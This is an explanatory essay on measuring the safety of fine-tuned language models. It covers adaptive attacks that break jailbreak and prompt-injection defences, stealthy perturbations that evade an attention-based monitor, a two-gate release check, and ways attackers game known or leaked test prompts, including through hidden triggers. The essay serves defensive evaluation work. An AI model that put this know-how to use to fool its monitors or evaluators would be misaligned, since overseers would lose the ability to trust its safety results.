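Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads while working for someone else). The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

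The researchers used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a public competition with over 500 participants. For each defence they picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. Two defences that rely on careful prompting had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks, but they let through more than 95% of attacks found by adaptive search. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detectors failed 71% of the time.

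One defence, MELON, depends on a hidden prompt. Automated search beat it 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy helped, but not much. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human participants 100%, though the human figure combines the efforts of many people.

These defences evaluate prompts and replies, not modified weights. The lesson probably also applies to fidelity metrics, because an attacker who can change a model's weights has more freedom than one who can only send it prompts.

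Knowing the defence can help an attacker more than having extra probes. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) measured the risk that remained after a defence when the attacker had 4, 8 or 16 probes to choose an attack. On Gemma 3, the risk from an attacker who ignored the defence rose only from 0.53 with 4 probes to 0.57 with 16, while an attacker who took the defence into account reached 0.85 with 4. On Qwen 3.8, the risk stayed below 0.05 for both attackers, and knowing the defence helped only at 16 probes.

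### Five properties that make a metric harder to exploit

1. It covers the safety slice. Otherwise, an attacker who leaves ordinary behaviour alone will pass.
2. It is a tail measure. Entesari and Fazlyab proved that a low average can hide frequent severe failures, and an attacker can choose where those failures fall.
3. Its rule is public, but its samples are secret and renewed. Outsiders can then find flaws in the rule, while nobody can train a model on the exact questions. Renewal matters because every use of a secret test reveals something about it.
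4. Satisfying it costs the attack its purpose. An attacker who wants a model that answers harmful requests loses nothing by keeping its maths score, but loses a great deal by making it refuse.
5. Its developers report it after an adaptive attack with a stated budget. Without the attack, a good score shows only that nobody has tried to beat the metric. Without the budget, nobody can tell how hard they tried.

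The table rates the metrics covered so far. In the fourth column, "possible" means an evaluator could use secret samples, though most of the studies did not. The last column shows whether anyone has deliberately tried to get a bad model or text past the metric.

| Metric | Covers the safety slice | Tail measure | Secret, renewed samples | Passing defeats the attack | Adaptive attack with stated budget |
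|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on ordinary text | No | No | Possible | No | No |
| Perplexity on a standard text | No | No | No | No | No |
| Benchmark retention | No | No | Possible | No | No |
| KL divergence on harmful requests, whole replies | Yes | No | Possible | Mostly | No |
| KL divergence on harmful requests, first tokens | Yes | No | Possible | No | Partly |
| Share of safety examples that got much worse | Yes | Yes | Possible | Partly | No |
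| Rate of harmful replies | Yes | No | Possible | Mostly | Partly |
| Index of refusal wording | Partly | No | Possible | No | No |
| Screen based on weight error | No | No | No samples | No | No |
| Perplexity filter on text | No | Partly | No samples | No | Partly |
| Activation matching | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

No metric has all five properties. The three at the top of the table, which defenders use most, do worst, and they are also the ones attackers want to satisfy anyway. The two rated "mostly" in the fifth column would force an attacker to restore the refusals, unless the harmful behaviour appears only with a hidden trigger. Activation matching does best overall, but its only adaptive test was fairly weak.

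Combining several weak metrics does not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when a defender combined several detectors. A model that keeps its ordinary behaviour will pass KL, perplexity and benchmark tests together about as easily as it passes any one of them.

### Worst-case divergence

An evaluator can take the idea of a tail measure to its limit and report only the largest change that a search can find. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, define such a measure for attacks on a model's input. A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. The attacker adds a small vector ζ to these embeddings, and the measure is

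the largest possible KL( P(next word | x + ζ) ‖ P(next word | x) ),

subject to ‖ζ‖² ≤ ρ and monitor(x + ζ) ≤ ε.

The attack budget, ρ, limits the total size of the change. The second limit, ε, requires the attack to stay hidden from a monitor. The monitor measures how widely the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use, spread their attention. The reading is close to zero when each head concentrates on one word. A lower worst-case divergence means a safer model, because even the strongest hidden attack within the budget changes the model's predictions little.

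Both limits matter. Nguyen and Zhu show that some changes can go undetected by the monitor because they lie in directions that no head uses to compute its attention weights. If such a change still alters the information that the heads pass on, an attacker can scale it up without affecting the monitor, and without the budget the measure could grow without limit. A worst-case figure therefore needs a stated budget, just as an average KL needs a stated reference set.

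They also prove an upper bound:

KL ≤ (L² / 4κ²) · ‖h − hₐ‖²,

where h and hₐ are the internal vectors that determine the next word before and after the attack, κ is the sampling temperature, and L limits how fast the output scores can change as h moves. The bound is useful because a search alone gives only a lower limit. If a program finds a divergence of 2 nats, the true maximum is at least 2, and a better search might find 5.

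In a small experiment, Nguyen and Zhu attacked GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M, two old models with 12 layers each. They used sentences of the form "The … the … because it is" and allowed only a fixed list of adjectives as the next word. GPT-2 had several large changes near or within the stealth limit, such as one from "open" to "closed" for a laboratory. Most of the large changes in GPT-Neo would have shown up on the monitor. This shows that the measure can distinguish between two models, but not that it predicts harm, because another of the large changes, from "open" to "unlocked", would matter to hardly anyone.

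A reviewer of a modified model has a different problem, because the weights have changed instead of the input. The same idea still applies if the reviewer searches over prompts:

W(B) = the largest KL( original ‖ modified ) found in B tries on harmful requests.

Every useful fine-tune will have a large divergence somewhere, often only in wording. The reviewer can exclude differences in wording by classifying each reply as refusing or complying before computing KL. For the tampered model in the one-in-a-thousand example, W is then 4.50 nats, although the mean KL over all prompts is only 0.0045 nats.

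The maximum never falls as B grows, so if it is used as a pass mark, two models can be compared only at the same B. A single odd prompt can also make a sound model fail. Nor can the maximum rule out a trigger protected by a digital signature, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient search of the model's outputs will find one. W(B) is probably more useful as a target for the people attacking the model than as the test itself.

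### A release check with two gates

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight chat model to answer questions about its accounting software. Before deciding whether to release it, the company needs to know whether the model still works and whether it still refuses harmful requests. In a single combined score, a good result on one can make up for a bad result on the other. With 90% of the weight on fidelity and 10% on safety, a model that keeps 99.5% of its capability and half its refusals scores 94.6%, the same as a model that keeps 94% of its capability and every refusal.

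The company therefore sets two gates, and a model must pass both.

The fidelity gate tests the model on ordinary questions. The model may lose at most 2 points on the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, and the company also records KL divergence on a sample of normal customer questions. If a tenth of the MMLU-Pro answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in score is √1,200 / 12,000, or 0.3 points, which is small enough to measure a 2-point loss well. The questions can be public because a company that cheated on them would mostly mislead itself about its own product, and an attacker would want the model to pass anyway.

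The safety gate uses harmful requests that the original model refuses. The company draws n of them at random from a large pool and counts how many the new model answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures, 300 prompts support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 prompts support 0.1%. For a service that receives a thousand harmful requests a day, those limits mean up to ten harmful answers a day or up to one.

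The limit rises if some prompts do fail:

| Failures | Upper limit with 300 prompts | Upper limit with 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

More prompts also make the test fairer to good models. Kaya's results show that even mild compression changes some individual replies, so a test that allows no failures will reject many harmless fine-tunes. If the company will accept a failure rate of up to 1% and the model's true rate is 0.5%, the model would pass a 300-prompt test with no failures allowed only 22% of the time. With 3,000 prompts, the company can allow 20 failures and still support the 1% limit, and the same model would pass about 92% of the time.

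The arithmetic holds only if the judge catches every harmful reply. The model judge that Kaya checked against hand labels may have caught only about 55% of them in one test. With a judge that poor, zero recorded failures in 3,000 prompts would support an upper limit of 0.18% on the rate of harmful replies, not 0.1%. Nasr and colleagues add that an attacker can learn to fool the judge, because it is a model too. For both reasons, a person should read a sample of the replies that the judge passed.

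The limit also applies only to the average over the whole pool. If the 3,000 prompts cover ten subjects equally, each subject has only 300, and the limit for each rises to about 1.8% if all ten limits must hold together with 95% confidence. An attacker who cares about one narrow subject could go undetected. If that subject makes up one prompt in 3,000 in the pool, a random sample of 3,000 will miss it 37% of the time. The company should therefore take extra samples on the most dangerous subjects.

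### Why seen prompts prove nothing

The 3/n limit holds only if the evaluator draws the prompts after the model is finished, or at least without the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who has the 3,000 prompts can train the model to refuse those and answer everything else. The test then records no failures, whatever the true failure rate. This training can guarantee a pass on 300 known prompts for a model that answers half of all harmful requests, which would have about a 1 in 10⁹⁰ chance of passing on 300 fresh ones.

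Partial leaks also weaken an evaluation. If the company tells a supplier which prompts failed, the supplier can fix only those and submit again. Even a pass-or-fail result helps a supplier who can submit many times. A model that fails 1% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing all 300 prompts in a fresh test, so if the supplier submits 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Doubling the test to 600 prompts lowers that chance to below 5%.

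The company can still include some old prompts in the test, without saying which, and compare the results on old and new prompts. A model that refuses every old prompt but only 90% of the new ones was probably trained on the old ones.

Secrecy works here because an attacker can pass a test with fresh prompts only by making the model refuse nearly all requests about topics like weapons or malware, which is what the company wants. This holds even though the attacker can easily guess the topics. A secret KL test on ordinary chats would give no such protection, because a typical attacker is willing to leave the model's behavior on those chats unchanged.

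Testing a model on fresh random prompts still reveals little about how it handles prompts that a hostile user writes with care. AgentDojo, the benchmark on which the injection-resistant model failed only 2% of the time, has 629 security cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). If those cases were a random sample, a 2% failure rate would support an upper limit of just over 3% on the true failure rate. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time because it didn't draw its prompts at random. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends testing with both held-out attacks, which show whether a defence generalises, and a new adaptive attack, which shows whether the defence has merely moved the weak point.

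### The attack, its budget and its cost

Before relying on the release check, the company should pay testers to try to beat it. The testers get the rule, the list of subjects, the retired prompts and the original model. They try to build a modified model that passes both gates and still gives useful harmful answers on a separate set of requests. The company should set the goal and the budget beforehand, and write down what each result would mean. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* does this for monitors of AI agents. If the monitors withstand a strong attacker who knows their policy, the field has some grounds for its current confidence, and if they fail, the reported numbers do not measure security.

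Recent papers state their attack budgets in different ways. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives its attacker a description of the defence and 200 evaluations per test case. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from attackers who know the defence, and it names the one defence for which the researchers lacked the resources to run an adaptive attack. Naming such gaps is good practice because readers otherwise can't tell an untested defence from a strong one.

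Researchers differ on whether to limit the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues don't, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break, and they give no credit to a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks equal numbers of queries, because success rates from different budgets aren't comparable and real attackers face costs and a risk of detection. Both approaches are reasonable, for different purposes. A company deciding whether to trust a metric should leave its testers' budget unlimited and report how much they had used when they first succeeded. Somebody comparing two metrics should use the same budget for both.

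For an open-weight release, the company also needs to know how easily others could remove the safeguards. Hossain and colleagues measure this with a capability floor, the minimum capability the model must retain after an attack. Testing several floors is more informative than testing one. If the highest harmfulness score is 0.3 at a floor of 90% and 0.8 at a floor of 80%, the defence works only against attackers who insist on a nearly undamaged model. The report should include floors of perhaps 95%, 90% and 80%, a run with no floor, and an absolute floor set by what the harmful task requires.

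The highest score also doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend to reach it. Suppose two models both reach 0.85 in a search of 40 trials, but 30 trials succeed against one model and only one against the other. At $50 a trial, an attacker choosing settings at random would expect to spend about $67 on the first model and $2,000 on the second. Hossain and colleagues report average harmfulness across malicious attacks as an indirect sign of how much searching an attacker might need. The number of successful trials and the cost per trial would be easier to interpret. Even a high cost is not a permanent barrier, since one person can pay it and then share the weights with everybody.

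### Secrecy, expense and publication

Secret prompts make a result harder to reproduce. The company can recover much of that reproducibility by publishing the rule, the way it builds the pool, and a cryptographic fingerprint of each test set before using it. When it retires a set, it publishes the prompts, and anybody can check them against the fingerprint and rerun the test on the same model. Another laboratory can also draw its own sample. Two samples of 3,000 from a model with a 1% failure rate should each give about 30 failures, with a standard deviation of about five, so 30 failures in one and 90 in the other would need explaining. Others still have to trust whoever holds the prompts, and an outside body is better placed for that role than the developer.

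The safety gate is less expensive to run than the adaptive attack. Kadadekar's tests took about an hour for 468 safety prompts on models of up to 7 billion weights. At that speed, 3,000 prompts would take a little over six hours. Most bad models would fail much sooner. One that answers a tenth of harmful requests has a 96% chance of failing at least once in the first 30 prompts, so a company could stop the test as soon as failures exceed its allowance. Skilled human attackers cost far more, and few companies could recruit 500 of them for every update. It seems sensible to attack the check itself thoroughly once, repeat this when the rule changes or attacks improve, and run only the two gates on routine updates.

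Publishing better metrics could help attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their automated attack, but argue that withholding it would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. This argument is convincing when the developer can replace the defence, but less so for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies already in circulation and a published attack would keep working on them.

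How much an evaluation helps attackers also depends on the metric. A better capability test helps people who remove safeguards, because it shows them which of their versions lost the least capability. A refusal test helps them much less, because scoring well on it means restoring the refusals. A developer could publish the evaluation rule and the results but withhold working attack settings for models that are already public. That would make the work harder for outsiders to check, and it would achieve nothing if the method is already widely known.

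### When European law treats a modified model as new

Evaluators can do all of this voluntarily, but the law matters for people who would rather not. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including technical documentation and, for the most advanced models, risk assessment and adversarial testing. Under the Act, a fine-tuned model can be a new model, but the Act does not specify when the person who modified it becomes a provider.

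Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

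Removing safeguards takes far less compute than that threshold. The Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, so for a given model the amount of text is a fair guide to compute. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would reach the threshold only if the modification used over 3 trillion. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, fine-tuning on half-poisoned data used 1,000 examples of at most 512 tokens, repeated 20 times, or about 10 million tokens in all. This is less than 1/300,000 of the threshold, yet on the maths task it made all three models more harmful. Editing refusals directly out of the weights can take even less compute.

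The criterion is only indicative, so a regulator could argue that a model without refusals poses a significantly different systemic risk however little compute the change took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes this look unlikely in practice. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold, and that most fine-tuning will fall below it. It also says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

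The Commission chose a high threshold so that small developers could adapt models without heavy paperwork. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold, calls the criterion forward-looking and says it may revise its approach. It reasons partly that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that original providers should foresee smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and cover them in their risk assessments. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

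A test based on behaviour might seem better than one based on compute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose one. They note that removing something from a model is much easier than adding a skill, and that compute doesn't register quantization at all. Their preferred measure compares the two models' capability levels in several broad areas and adds up the differences:

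d = Σᵢ | original capabilityᵢ − modified capabilityᵢ |.

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. A careful removal of refusals would score close to zero on this test because it leaves capabilities intact, so the test would have the same weakness as benchmark retention. The researchers note that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest adding a profile of propensities in future work. They also discuss comparing the two models' answers question by question, which a regulator could do for particular subjects. If the regulator used harmful requests, with new ones each time, this comparison would come close to the safety gate of a release check.
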